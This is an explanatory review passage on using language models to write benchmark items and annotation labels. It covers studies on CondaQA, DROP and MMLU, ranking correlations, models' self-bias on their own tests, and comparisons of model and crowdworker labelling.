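The researchers' method of choosing prompts makes such luck more likely. They revised a prompt until its sample looked good and then ran the larger check on the best prompt, but the best of several small samples tends to be a lucky one. The compositional edits show a bigger drop, from 13 of 16 to 65 of 100. Even with the larger check, which found 102 of 115 questions valid, the true rate for DROP could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 93%.

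### A blind comparison by 16 researchers

Gill and colleagues then asked 16 natural language processing researchers, all of whom had or were pursuing doctorates, to imagine they were building a test of reasoning. The researchers saw a human-written item and a GPT-4 Turbo item side by side, unlabelled and in random order. They chose the one that better met the specification and marked any they thought invalid.

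The published percentages correspond to 31 comparisons for each type of CondaQA item and 32 for each type of DROP item.

| Item | GPT-4 Turbo's preferred | Human preferred | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| CondaQA questions | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| CondaQA paraphrase edits | 10 | 6 | 15 |
| CondaQA scope edits | 12 | 11 | 8 |
| CondaQA affirmative edits | 9 | 6 | 16 |
| DROP questions | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| DROP compositional edits | 6 | 11 | 15 |
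| Total | 56 | 50 | 82 |

The 9 for affirmative edits is the number that completes the row, since the printed percentages add up to only 91%.

Gill and colleagues report that the researchers generally preferred the generated edits. When questions are counted too, they preferred the generated version for five of the six types of item, but the overall split of 56 to 50 could easily be chance. The comparison is better evidence that experts could not see much difference in quality, which matters more to a dataset builder who plans to check the data by reading samples.

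The validity ratings are harder to interpret. The next table compares the 16 researchers' ratings with those of the team member who had judged the items during development.

| Item | GPT-4 Turbo's: valid according to the 16 researchers | GPT-4 Turbo's: valid according to the team member | Human: valid according to the 16 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CondaQA questions | 65% | 77% | 58% |
| CondaQA paraphrase edits | 77% | 90% | 65% |
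| CondaQA scope edits | 65% | 87% | 61% |
| CondaQA affirmative edits | 84% | 94% | 90% |
| DROP questions | 81% | 84% | 78% |
| DROP compositional edits | 78% | 53% | 84% |

The researchers rejected 42% of the human-written CondaQA questions, although the dataset's builders had five people answer each development and test question and kept most of these questions only if at least four people agreed. An item can have an agreed answer and still break the guidelines, but the high rejection rate also suggests that the researchers applied the guidelines more literally than the people who wrote them. Gill and colleagues similarly suggest that the crowdworkers interpreted the definitions in slightly different ways and added some flair, while GPT-4 Turbo's items were simpler and kept closer to the wording. If so, a strict validity check favors plain items, which are also likely to be easy.

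Some of the disagreements were about how to read a passage. For example, GPT-4 Turbo generated a question about how many years passed between the end of one war and the beginning of the Great Northern War. The passage mentions a series of conflicts "that only ended with the Great Northern War in 1720". The team member took 1720 as the year the war ended, so the question had no answer. The researchers accepted the question, probably because they thought the war began in 1720.

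Other faults show up only when someone tries to work out the answer. One compositional edit asked for the sum of two percentages of Ukraine's population, those who were not Christian and those who were non-believers or atheists. These groups overlap by an unknown amount, so the sum can't be calculated. A reviewer who only checks for an added reasoning step will find one and approve the edit. This may partly explain why the researchers accepted so many more compositional edits than the team member did.

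### Scores on the human and generated versions

For the difficulty test, Gill and colleagues started from the generated items that the team member had judged valid. Three workers on Prolific answered each one, and an item stayed in the test if at least two agreed. The human items came from the same passages. They ran seven models five times on each version: GPT-4 Turbo itself, GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B.

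On DROP, all seven models scored significantly higher on the generated version, on single questions and on bundles. GPT-4 Turbo had an F1 of 61.7 on the human-written questions and 83.0 on the ones it wrote. DROP uses the usual F1 measure of overlap between answers, except that an answer with the wrong number scores zero.

The results on CondaQA were less uniform. Five models scored higher on the generated version, and most of these differences were significant. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher on the human version, and their differences were significant on full bundles and on affirmative edits. Both were much less accurate on GPT-4 Turbo's affirmative edits than on the crowdworkers', and Gill and colleagues found no pattern in the errors.

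GPT-4 Turbo may have had an advantage on items it had written. But Claude and Qwen, which come from other companies, also did better on the generated items, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Some published examples suggest why the generated items were easier. A passage about the southern sky says that the pole star Sigma Octantis is more than one degree from the pole and barely visible on a clear night. The crowdworker asked whether inexperienced sailors could easily use it to find their direction to within one degree on a cloudless night. GPT-4 Turbo asked whether navigators could rely on it under cloudy skies or in light-polluted areas. The answer to GPT-4 Turbo's question would be "no" for almost any star, so a model can answer correctly without reading the passage.

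In a DROP example, the crowdworker asked how many yards longer the last touchdown of a football game was than the first. GPT-4 Turbo asked how many touchdowns Kevin Smith scored. The passage describes Smith's last touchdown as "his second of the game", which gives the answer away. In other pairs, the two questions are about equally good. For the manatee passage, GPT-4 Turbo asked whether a canine tooth could belong to an adult manatee, and the crowdworker asked nearly the same thing about premolars.

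GPT-4 Turbo's CondaQA questions were also shorter, averaging 18 words compared with 27 for the human-written ones. Ravichander and colleagues had found that one model's accuracy fell as questions got longer, while people could still answer the long ones reliably. Length itself may make questions harder for the model, or long questions may contain more conditions to check, like the cloudless night and the single degree.

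Copying is unlikely to explain much of the difference. In a sample of 50 generated questions per dataset, nine DROP questions and no CondaQA questions paraphrased a human question on the same passage. DROP has up to 70 human questions per passage, so some of those nine are probably coincidences.

### How much easier the generated items were

The 21-point gap for GPT-4 Turbo on DROP depends on an unusual set of human-written questions. Gill and colleagues noticed that the models scored well below the published DROP results on these questions, so they also tested GPT-4o on 1,000 questions from DROP's ordinary test set. It scored 83.1, almost the same as its 83.9 on the generated questions, so GPT-4 Turbo's questions were hardly easier for GPT-4o than typical DROP questions.

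The unusual questions were the ones that had compositional edits in DROP's contrast set. Experts had chosen them for editing, and questions that allow another reasoning step may already be harder. Gill and colleagues considered whether the cause was the high share of numerical answers, which receive no partial credit, but rejected this because the generated set had an even higher share (97% compared with 77%). The passages may also be harder than average, in which case the ordinary test set is too easy a comparison. DROP's test set has about 16 human questions per passage, so a random selection from the same passages would largely show whether the difficulty comes from the passages or from the experts' choice of questions.

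The comparison of DROP bundles has a similar problem. Gardner and colleagues wrote the human edits themselves and made the reasoning harder, because many of the crowdworkers' questions were artificially easy. For example, the most common answer to questions beginning "How many" was "2". The bundle scores therefore compare GPT-4 Turbo with specialists in the field rather than with crowdworkers.

CondaQA allows a fairer comparison, since trained crowdworkers wrote both the questions and the edits, but here the samples are very small. After the checks, the generated version had 59 usable questions on original passages and only 44 complete bundles. The sampling error of a score is roughly

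standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score and n is the number of items. For a model that completes half of 44 bundles, this is 7.5 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 15 points either way. For a model that answers 75% of 59 questions correctly, the margin is about 11 points. The standard deviations that Gill and colleagues report don't include this uncertainty. They measure how much a model's score varied over five runs on the same items, and so do the significance tests. A significant difference means that the model would probably show it again on these items, but another 44 bundles could give a different result.

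Gill and colleagues found that the models ranked differently on the two versions of CondaQA and concluded that generated tests can't reliably replace human ones, even for comparing models. The small sample weakens this claim most, because 44 bundles are too few to separate some of the models. On the full human development set, Llama 3.3 had a bundle consistency of 48.5% and o3-mini 45.9%, a difference of about one bundle in 44.

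The order of these two models also depends on the test format. In the main results, a model answered the question for all four passages in a single chat. When each passage had its own chat, o3-mini's consistency on the same human items fell to 40.3% and Llama's to 36.2%, which reversed their order. Synthetic versions of some other tests have preserved the ranking of models, and this experiment is too small to show that GPT-4 Turbo's items were worse at this.

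The same caution applies to the two exceptions, because the generated affirmative edits that Llama and Gemini did so badly on come from only 52 usable pairs of passages. It also applies to the five models that scored higher on the generated version. They all answered the same few dozen questions, so if GPT-4 Turbo happened to write an easy batch, all their scores would rise. Overall, the evidence still suggests that GPT-4 Turbo's items were easier than those of trained crowdworkers, but it doesn't reliably show by how much.

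### Whether the filters made the items easy

Gill and colleagues suggest that their prompts and filters may have made the items more valid but less difficult. The filters were calls to GPT-4 Turbo, so an item could pass only if that model could classify it as valid. For scope edits, the filter used a question to check whether the negation now applied to something else. It would reject a valid edit that was too subtle for GPT-4 Turbo to detect, just as a self-consistency check can discard a good item that the model answers incorrectly.

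The last DROP filter rejected questions that required outside knowledge, which may have removed another source of difficulty. Dua and colleagues acknowledge that some of the human-written questions need a limited knowledge of sports. Such questions may break the rule that the passage should contain everything needed to answer them, but they are also hard for models.

Other filters removed easier questions instead. DROP's filter for simple questions rejected those that needed only one part of the passage, and CondaQA's rejected questions about plain facts. All 16 paraphrase edits sampled before filtering were valid, so the filters had few faults to remove there. The Prolific workers' agreement check probably dropped some hard items along with the ambiguous ones, but CondaQA's own check was stricter, usually requiring four out of five people to agree. A direct test would check whether models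 score lower on the valid questions that were rejected than on the ones that passed.

The crowdsourcing and the prompting had different aims, and this may matter more than the filters. CondaQA's crowdworkers were asked for challenging questions and could earn a bonus for creativity, and DROP's had to write questions that BiDAF could not answer. Gill and colleagues revised GPT-4 Turbo's prompts until the items were valid, and measured their difficulty afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that valid items from a model can be easy, but not how hard GPT-4 Turbo's items would have been if the researchers had selected its prompts for difficulty.

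### Costs

Gill and colleagues describe model-written items as orders of magnitude cheaper than crowdsourced ones, which is true of writing the items but not of checking them. They paid Prolific workers $1,744 for 1,242 answers, or about $1.40 each. With three answers per item, the answers alone cost about $4.20 for each question and passage.

The human datasets cost less than that in total. Dua and colleagues spent $60,000 on Mechanical Turk for all of DROP, including validation, or 62 cents per question. CondaQA paid $8 for a task that produced three edits of a passage, at least three questions, and an answer to each question for all four passages. That is at most 67 cents per answered question, before bonuses and checking. These comparisons are somewhat unfair to GPT-4 Turbo, because DROP's builders collected additional answers only for the development and test questions, and Gill and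 colleagues' study was too small to benefit from economies of scale. But a test set needs reliable answers whoever writes the questions, and using a model to write the questions for almost nothing does not reduce the cost of those answers.

Developing the prompts also took a lot of expert time. One researcher judged 421 questions and 926 edits by hand, and the team read passages from the two datasets more than a thousand times.

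### Asking for harder items

To remedy this, a builder can ask the model for difficult questions, but can't use such a model's own ratings to tell whether the request worked. *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025) shows this with programming problems. The researchers gave GPT-4o the titles of 21 hard problems and had it write 385 new ones meant to be equally hard. When they asked GPT-4o to rate the new problems, it labelled 384 of them medium and one hard. GPT-4o also labelled most of the real hard problems easy, so its ratings don't prove that the new ones were too easy.

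Newer models write problems that other models rate very highly. *CHIMERA* (2026) compared mathematics and physics problems by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro with problems from HLE, a human-curated collection. Two other models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged them blind for clarity, soundness and depth of reasoning, and both gave the generated problems higher average scores. However, both judges came from the same companies as the writers. More importantly, the 16 researchers also rated the quality of GPT-4 Turbo's items highly, yet those items were easier for most models.

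A dataset builder has to run models on items to find out how hard they are. *InfoSynth* (2026) describes this approach as accurate but computationally intensive. Gill and colleagues point out that the human work costs more, because each new prompt would require another round of validity checks and at least three answers per item before the scores were meaningful.

Dataset builders can also keep only the items that models get wrong, as Chomphooyod and colleagues did with GPT-5.2's inference pairs, but this filter tends to keep mislabelled items too. Gardner and colleagues avoided filtering their contrast sets this way because it fits the test to the weaknesses of the models used to filter.

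A third approach is to have people edit a model's drafts to make them harder, instead of writing items from scratch. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods of this kind. For MATH², a set of difficult mathematics questions, several models wrote and revised the problems and solutions, and human annotators then developed the questions further and checked the answers with help from models. This approach keeps the cheap first draft but still pays people for the work that GPT-4 Turbo did least well.

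## MMLU rebuilt from documents and the ranking of models

GPT-4 Turbo's questions for CondaQA and DROP were mostly valid but easier than the human-written ones for most models. In *YourBench* (2025), by contrast, language models were used to rebuild seven subjects of MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of knowledge, for under $2 per subject. The paper reports that the new questions were harder on average than the originals, and that the eight models tested on both versions ranked in the same order.

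MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) covers 57 subjects, with questions that students collected from existing exams and practice tests. The experiment tests whether a generated dataset can rank models in the same order as the original. It doesn't compare models with crowdworkers as question writers, because crowdworkers didn't write MMLU.

### From documents to questions

YourBench is a program that turns a set of documents into a test. It converts the documents to plain text, splits them into passages and has a model summarise each document. The model is instructed to note the main topic, the key points and any web page leftovers to ignore, and then to write a summary of three to five sentences. The summary gives the question writer context that a single passage may lack.

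Several models then write questions about the passages, each with an answer and quotations from the text to support it. The program compares the quotations with the document and discards items whose quotations don't match closely enough. This check takes little computation and can catch invented evidence, but it can't show that the answer follows from the quotation, because a model could quote a sentence accurately and still misread it.

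Finally, the program removes near-duplicates. It represents the meaning of each question as a list of numbers, groups questions whose lists are very similar, and keeps one from each group.

People who checked a sample of YourBench's questions judged about 85% of them valid. That is between GPT-4 Turbo's final rates for CondaQA (73%) and DROP (89%), though the standards differed.

### Spearman correlation

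To compare the two versions of MMLU, the researchers averaged each model's scores over the seven subjects and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of averages. If no models are tied, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, and exactly reversed rankings give −1. If four models rank A, B, C, D on one test and A, C, B, D on the other, two of the models have moved by one place. The sum of d² is 2, and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Kendall's tau for the same swap is 0.67, so values of the two measures are not interchangeable.

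YourBench's rebuilt MMLU ranked eight models in the same order as the original (ρ = 1.00). Two unrelated rankings would have a 1 in 40,320 chance of matching exactly, so this is not a coincidence. But a perfect ρ is easy to get when the models differ greatly in ability. The table shows two hypothetical groups of four models taking a 100-question test, assuming their errors are independent.

| Group | True accuracy | Standard error of the gap between neighbours | Chance that the test ranks all four correctly |
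|---|---|---|---|
| Widely spaced | 80%, 65%, 50%, 30% | 6 to 7 points | About 97% |
| Closely spaced | 72%, 71%, 70%, 69% | 6 to 7 points | Under 10% |

The test is equally good in both rows, but a builder would almost certainly report a correlation of 1.00 after trying it on the first group and almost certainly would not after trying it on the second. *STRABLE* (2026) derives the more general result that, as two benchmarks grow, the disagreement between their rankings comes to depend only on the pair of models that is hardest to tell apart.

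### What the perfect correlation rests on

Three of the eight models in the YourBench experiment had averages within 0.6 percentage points of one another, so their order could easily have been different. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) estimates that a test of 899 questions can't reliably separate models less than about two points apart. The averages printed in the YourBench paper give a ρ of 0.93, but averages recalculated from its subject scores give 1.00. With eight models, ρ would be 0.93 if, for example, one model dropped two places and two others each moved up one.

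The paper also reports a much lower correlation of 0.30 across all 56 pairs of scores, one for each model in each subject. This correlation can be low even if the order of the models stays the same within every subject. Suppose two models score 80% and 70% on the original version of one subject and 50% and 40% on the new version. In another subject, they score 50% and 40% on the original and 70% and 60% on the new version. The same model scores higher every time, yet the correlation over the four pairs is −0.6, because the subject that was easier in the original is harder in the new version. The low figure therefore shows at least that the new test did not preserve the subjects' relative difficulty.

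A dataset builder who wants a test on one subject needs to know how well the rankings agree within a single subject. Neither number measures this directly, because averaging over seven subjects removes much of the noise that a single-subject test would have.

Researchers often validate new benchmarks by comparing rankings in this way. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) found that often overlooked choices can change the outcome considerably. According to *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), they recommend using at least ten models of varying ability, because correlations from smaller sets depend heavily on which models are included. YourBench used eight, slightly fewer than recommended.

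The correlation between two rankings of models can depend as much on the choice of test cases as on the choice of models. *RehearsalBench* (2026) compares the ranking of 12 models on a benchmark about the effects of changes at companies with their ranking on real changes. The correlation was 0.92, but it fell to 0.73 when two changes at US banks were left out. One model came second on the benchmark and fifth on the real changes, largely because the models in fourth to eighth place had nearly equal scores.

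A perfect correlation is also too much to expect of a replacement, since even established tests of similar skills don't correlate perfectly with each other. In *Benchmark^2* (2026), the two general reasoning tests that matched most closely, DROP and BBH, had a tau of 0.85.

### Why the new questions were harder

This may be partly because MMLU doesn't give the model a passage. Questions about obscure details are therefore hard, because the model has to remember answers it could easily look up in a passage. CondaQA and DROP supply the passage, so a question is difficult only if it requires difficult reasoning, which many of GPT-4 Turbo's questions did not.

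The Indonesian and Sundanese questions complicate this explanation. They also tested knowledge without a passage, yet the ones GPT-4 Turbo wrote were still generally easier than the human ones. However, GPT-4 Turbo had only a list of concepts, whereas YourBench's models had documents full of specific facts, so the source documents may matter more than whether the questions test knowledge. A dataset builder could check this by giving a model articles about Indonesian food and seeing whether its questions become more specific.

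Using several models to write the questions is a less convincing explanation. It should add variety, but there is no obvious reason it would make the average question harder. The description of the MMLU experiment also doesn't name the models that wrote the questions.

Averaging over subjects can't explain why the new questions were harder overall, but it can hide exceptions. In virology and anatomy, seven of the eight models scored higher on the new questions than on the originals. Averaging may also help explain why YourBench kept the order of the models while Gill and colleagues, using a few dozen items from one dataset, found that the ranking changed on CondaQA.

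The scores may also have been lower because some of the new questions had wrong recorded answers. And MMLU has been on the web since 2020, so the tested models may have seen its questions during training, which would make the original look easier than it is. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found signs of this with two other human-made tests, MATH and MMLU-Pro. Some models did worse relative to their competitors on generated tests than on the human-made ones, and they traced this to the models having already seen the human-made tests.

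Models may have scored lower on YourBench's questions because the questions are better, because they are faulty, or because the models had memorised the original ones. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to have people answer the new questions, then compare the models' scores on only the questions that people could answer reliably.

### Rankings on other generated tests

Other experiments suggest that the agreement between rankings depends heavily on the task. In *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024) had six models write new test items for six existing datasets, using a few real items as examples. The models were the larger and smaller versions of GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mixtral. All six then took every test, each with 200 items.

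When the task was to identify what a user wants, such as a flight time, the correlation with the model ranking on the real dataset was mostly 0.94 after averaging over the tests from all six writers. With six models, that means only one pair of neighbours swapped places. When the task was to find names in texts about politics, the correlation was 0.71 if only exact matches counted but 0.20 if partial matches also counted. Only the scoring rule differed, because the items and the models' answers were the same.

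Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, ran a larger comparison with newer models. Six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote new versions of four tests on computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Some of the tests had versions in Chinese or with pictures. The models worked from an outline of each test's topics and terms instead of its questions. They produced 16,669 items, of which 89% passed the filters, and a panel of ten models answered them. For the English computer science test, eight models wrote items and twelve answered them.

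How well the rankings held up varied sharply between tests. Zheng and colleagues took the reference ranking either from the original test or from the combined results of the generated tests, so the comparison is not always with people's work. Agreement with the combined results shows that different writers produce similar rankings, but not that a human-written test would give the same one.

Zheng and colleagues also measured discrimination, which is how strongly success on an item correlates with success on the rest of the test. An item that strong models get right and weak ones get wrong has high discrimination. An item with a wrong answer key usually has low discrimination, however hard it seems. Writers with more rejected items tended to produce less discriminating tests, with a correlation of −0.62. Zheng and colleagues concluded that many tests that look hard are just faulty.

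That is plausible, but the correlation comes from only six writers. It weakens to about −0.15 without GPT-5 mini, which had the fewest rejected items (3.5%) and the highest discrimination. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the second-fewest rejected items (5.0%) but the second-lowest discrimination.

Models' skill at answering questions poorly predicted their skill at writing tests, with a Spearman correlation of 0.37. For COPA, the correlation between accuracy and the share of valid items was 0.87. Some of this difference may arise because the models that wrote COPA items ranged from near chance to near perfect, while Zheng and colleagues' models were probably much closer in ability, so small differences could reorder them.

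### Whether models do better on their own questions

A generated test may also favour the model that wrote it. Comparing a model's score on its own test with its scores on other tests isn't enough to detect this, because some tests are easier for everyone. Maheshwari and colleagues therefore began by measuring how far each model was above or below the average on each test:

lead = model's score − average score of all models on the same test

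They then defined a bias factor:

bias factor = lead on its own test − average lead on the other models' tests

If a model scores 10 points above average on its own test and 5 points above average on the others, its bias factor is 0.05. Averaged over the six datasets, the factor ranged from about −0.04 for the smaller Llama 3 to 0.06 for the smaller Mixtral. The mean across all six models was only about 0.01.

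Maheshwari and colleagues concluded that smaller models favour their own data more than larger ones do, but their results hardly support this. They acknowledge that GPT-4o had a higher factor than GPT-4o mini. The average they print for the larger Llama 3 (−0.095) is the sum of its six values. The true average is −0.016, so the smaller Llama 3 also had a lower factor than the larger one. Only the Mixtral family fits their conclusion, and more than half of the smaller Mixtral model's total comes from one dataset of tweets.

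Yuan and colleagues found a clearer advantage for models on their own tests by using human-made tests as the baseline. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models, on both the model's own test and the human-made one. Self-bias is the first ratio minus the second. A model that is exactly average on the human-made test but scores 66% on its own test, where the average is 60%, has a self-bias of 0.10. Across seven models, self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

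They then looked for the cause by changing one part of the test at a time:

| Change | Self-bias in mathematics | Self-bias in language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Human questions and answers, with the questions reworded by the tested model | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| The tested model's questions, reworded and answered by o3-mini in place of people | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Human questions, with answers by the tested model | 0.092 | 0.055 |

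Most of the advantage came from the answer key. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to make the same mistake when taking the test, so its wrong answer is marked correct. This supports the suggestion that human checking of the answers is why Roemmele and Gordon's models had no consistent advantage on their own valid COPA items.

Xu and colleagues separated writing from scoring in their translation tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, and an independent program scored the translations. Each model ranked between 0.09 and 0.24 places higher, out of three, on its own texts than on the other models' texts. The advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places when the models also did the scoring. It almost disappeared when they wrote the texts in English and the independent program did the scoring, probably because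 their English is more varied and less distinctive.

Search engines are a similar case. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) reports little or no bias towards systems built on the model that wrote the test, but calls the result preliminary. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, 2025) later found a bias.

Using several models as writers reduces self-bias. When Yuan and colleagues combined questions from three models, the average self-bias was 0.031, and with seven it was 0.008. Much of this reduction is dilution, since each model writes only a third or a seventh of the test. The correlation between the models' scores on the generated and human tests also rose, from 0.909 to 0.937. Maheshwari and colleagues likewise recommend averaging over several writers, but in their results this didn't always help. For partial matches in the political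 texts, three of the six writers' tests matched the real ranking better than the average did.

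## Labels chosen by models and people under the same codebook

The advantage models had on their own tests came mostly from the answer key, which they fill in by judging text instead of writing it. Labelling also requires judging text, and models and people can label the same texts under the same instructions. On political texts, recent models agree with careful human coders about as well as the coders agree with each other, and better than crowdworkers do. Inference labels are harder to assess, because people often disagree about them and a model's single answer doesn't show that disagreement.

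### Fourteen coding tasks

Political scientists often sort large collections of text using a codebook, a set of written rules for when a label applies. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published studies, such as whether a campaign message attacks the opponent or whether a speech at the United Nations presents climate change as a security threat. They drew 100 random texts for each question and ran 13 models on them, from Mistral 7B, released in May 2024, to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026.

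The three researchers also labelled every text themselves, without discussing the difficult ones. They are PhD students trained in political science, but they had not practised labelling for these tasks, and a team that had practised together would probably have agreed more. They recruited 165 crowdworkers, who each labelled 20 texts for one task.

Few of the original studies had published a codebook, so Nakamura and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to draft one from each article, then corrected the drafts. The models, the researchers and the crowdworkers all used the same version of each codebook.

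### Krippendorff's alpha

If two coders agree on 90% of texts, that may be impressive or almost meaningless, depending on how common each label is. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from all the coders' labels would differ. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

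Suppose two coders disagree on ten of 100 texts. If each answers "yes" for half of the texts, random labels would differ about 50% of the time, and alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.50, or 0.80. But if each answers "yes" for only ten texts, random labels would differ about 18% of the time, and alpha falls to 1 − 0.10/0.18, or about 0.45.

The real tasks show the same effect. The three researchers agreed 90% of the time on whether diplomats were discussing commercial issues, with an alpha of 0.37. They agreed only 72% of the time on whether a text was about gun control, but alpha was slightly higher, at 0.41. Across the 14 tasks, alpha ranged from 0.87 for attacks on an opponent to −0.02 for emotive language in parliament.

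### Models and crowdworkers compared with the coders

Nakamura and colleagues divided the tasks into the seven with the highest human agreement and the seven with the lowest. The table gives the average alpha in each half. It leaves out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse than the others.

| Tasks | Coders with each other | Models with the coders |
|---|---|---|
| Higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
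| Lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

In the half of the tasks with lower human agreement, all 12 of these models agreed with the coders more than the coders agreed with each other. This can happen if the models make fewer careless mistakes than people do, but part of the explanation is probably statistical. The researchers sorted the tasks by human agreement, so tasks on which the coders happened to agree unusually little were more likely to land in this half. Averaging over all 14 tasks avoids this problem. The coders' alpha is then about 0.45, and each model's must be between 0.38 and 0.54.

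The reconstructed codebooks may have lost some of the original studies' distinctions, so Nakamura and colleagues repeated the comparison on three more datasets with detailed codebooks by other researchers. In one, six experts had sorted sentences from British party manifestos into economic policy, social policy or neither. The experts agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.45, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts at about 0.44. The best models also matched the original coders on nostalgia in manifestos. Weaker models did not always reach the human level.

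On the texts the crowdworkers labelled, their alpha with the three coders averaged 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models, and the models scored higher on 11 of the 14 tasks. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because for each task the researchers gave the crowdworkers only the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least.

For two of the tasks, five specialists with doctorates labelled the same 20 texts. On the texts that were easy for the models, the models matched the specialists 90% of the time and the crowdworkers only 68%. The crowdworkers also agreed with each other only 60% of the time on these texts, which suggests carelessness or a poor grasp of the codebook more than difficult material. On the contested texts, the crowdworkers matched the specialists 66% of the time, compared with 56% for the models and 60% agreement among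 the specialists themselves. With only ten contested texts per task, the crowdworkers' lead there may be due to chance.

The crowdworkers also had little chance to learn the task. Half of them finished the survey in under 13 minutes, and they received no training or feedback. CondaQA's workers, by contrast, had passed an exam and received months of comments. The result therefore supports replacing untrained crowdworkers with models but gives little evidence on whether models can replace trained ones.

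### Texts that divide both models and people

Two annotators can have the same alpha with a third while making completely different mistakes. Nakamura and colleagues therefore checked whether the models disagreed on the same texts as the people. They measured disagreement among the models with Gini impurity:

Gini impurity = 2p(1 − p)

Here p is the share of models that answer "yes". The result is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the 13, with replacement, differ. If ten models answer "yes" and three answer "no", it is 2 × 10/13 × 3/13, or about 0.36. It is 0 when all the models agree and almost 0.5 when they split seven to six.

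In the half of the tasks with higher human agreement, Gini impurity averaged 0.075 for texts the three coders agreed on and 0.250 for texts they disagreed on. The impurity of an eleven-to-two split is close to 0.250. In the other half of the tasks, the averages were almost the same, at 0.085 and 0.239. The crowdworkers also disagreed more on texts that divided the coders or the models.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, so a model that differs from a human coder isn't necessarily wrong. They recommend running several models and having people review the texts on which the models differ. This would save a lot of human effort, but it would miss any text that all the models mislabel in the same way, so it makes sense to review some of the texts on which they agree as well.

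A builder who uses only one model could try to find the texts that divide people by running the model several times and checking where its answers change. This worked for some models but not others. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B changed its answer at least once in ten runs on 41% of the texts that divided the coders and on 11% of the rest. Google's Gemma 3 models hardly ever changed their answers, even on texts that divided people.

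### A clearer codebook

Nakamura and colleagues tested whether clearer rules reduce disagreement between coders, using advice given to American leaders during Cold War crises. Three coders judged whether each text dealt mainly with an adversary's politics or with military matters, and their agreement was low, with an alpha of only 0.27. One of the researchers then wrote a new codebook with clearer definitions, examples and guidance for mixed cases. When the same three coders labelled the texts again, alpha rose to 0.64.

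Some of that gain may have come from practice, since the coders had already labelled these texts once. The crowdworkers' results are a better test because the researchers randomly assigned different workers to the two versions. The Gini impurity of the workers' labels fell from 0.42 to 0.29. Their agreement with the coders rose from 60% to 66%, but a change of that size could be due to chance.

Most of the newer models also agreed more with the coders under the new codebook, and several reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, two of the smallest models, agreed less than before. A codebook that helps people can therefore make a small model's labels worse, possibly because longer instructions are harder for small models to apply.

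The researchers also tried 64 versions of the prompt on seven open models, one for each combination of six optional components. Explicit rules for "yes", "no" and borderline cases helped most, raising agreement with the coders by about three percentage points. Assigning the model a role added about one point, and asking it to reason step by step added less. The written rules that a crowdworker needs for labelling therefore also seem to be the most useful part of a model's prompt.

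### GPT-4 and a well-run Mechanical Turk pipeline

The idea that models label better than crowdworkers became popular in 2023, when Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli published *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks*. According to Nakamura and colleagues, early models matched reference labels from human annotators more often than crowdworkers did.

He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, objected that such comparisons between models and crowdworkers were unfair to crowdsourcing. Many used texts that had been online before the models' training ended. They also tended to score workers individually, whereas dataset builders normally remove careless workers and combine several labels for each item.

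Zeyu He and colleagues therefore ran a more careful comparison. They took the abstracts of 200 biomedical papers published in 2022 or later, after GPT-4's training data ended, and divided them into 3,177 short segments to be labelled as background, purpose, method, finding or other. The 415 Mechanical Turk workers had passed a qualification task, and the researchers checked their work after each batch and excluded those who did badly. Half of the workers used a basic web page, and half used a more advanced one with colour coding and a delay that discouraged rushing. Each segment received 20 labels from each group.

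GPT-4 received the workers' full instructions and the whole abstract. A pathologist who had helped design the labelling scheme supplied the reference labels.

| Source of labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, majority vote, nobody excluded | 44.2% to 47.7% |
| Crowdworkers, best pipeline | 81.5% |
| GPT-4 | 83.6% |
| PhD student in informatics who knew the scheme well | 85.9% |
| GPT-4 and crowdworkers combined, best pipeline | 87.5% |

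The large gap between the first two rows shows how much the method of combining labels matters. A majority vote counts every worker equally, and most of these workers were right only 20% to 30% of the time. The best pipeline used one-coin Dawid-Skene, which estimates how reliable each worker is. It starts with provisional labels and checks how often each worker matches them. It then recomputes the labels, giving more weight to reliable workers, and repeats both steps until the labels stop changing.

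The 81.5% slightly favors the crowd because He et al. picked the best of 48 pipelines by checking them against the reference labels. The pipelines combined eight methods, two web pages and three ways of treating excluded workers' labels. Someone without reference labels might have chosen a much worse pipeline. The method used in the best pipeline scored only 51.7% on the advanced page when it kept the excluded workers' labels.

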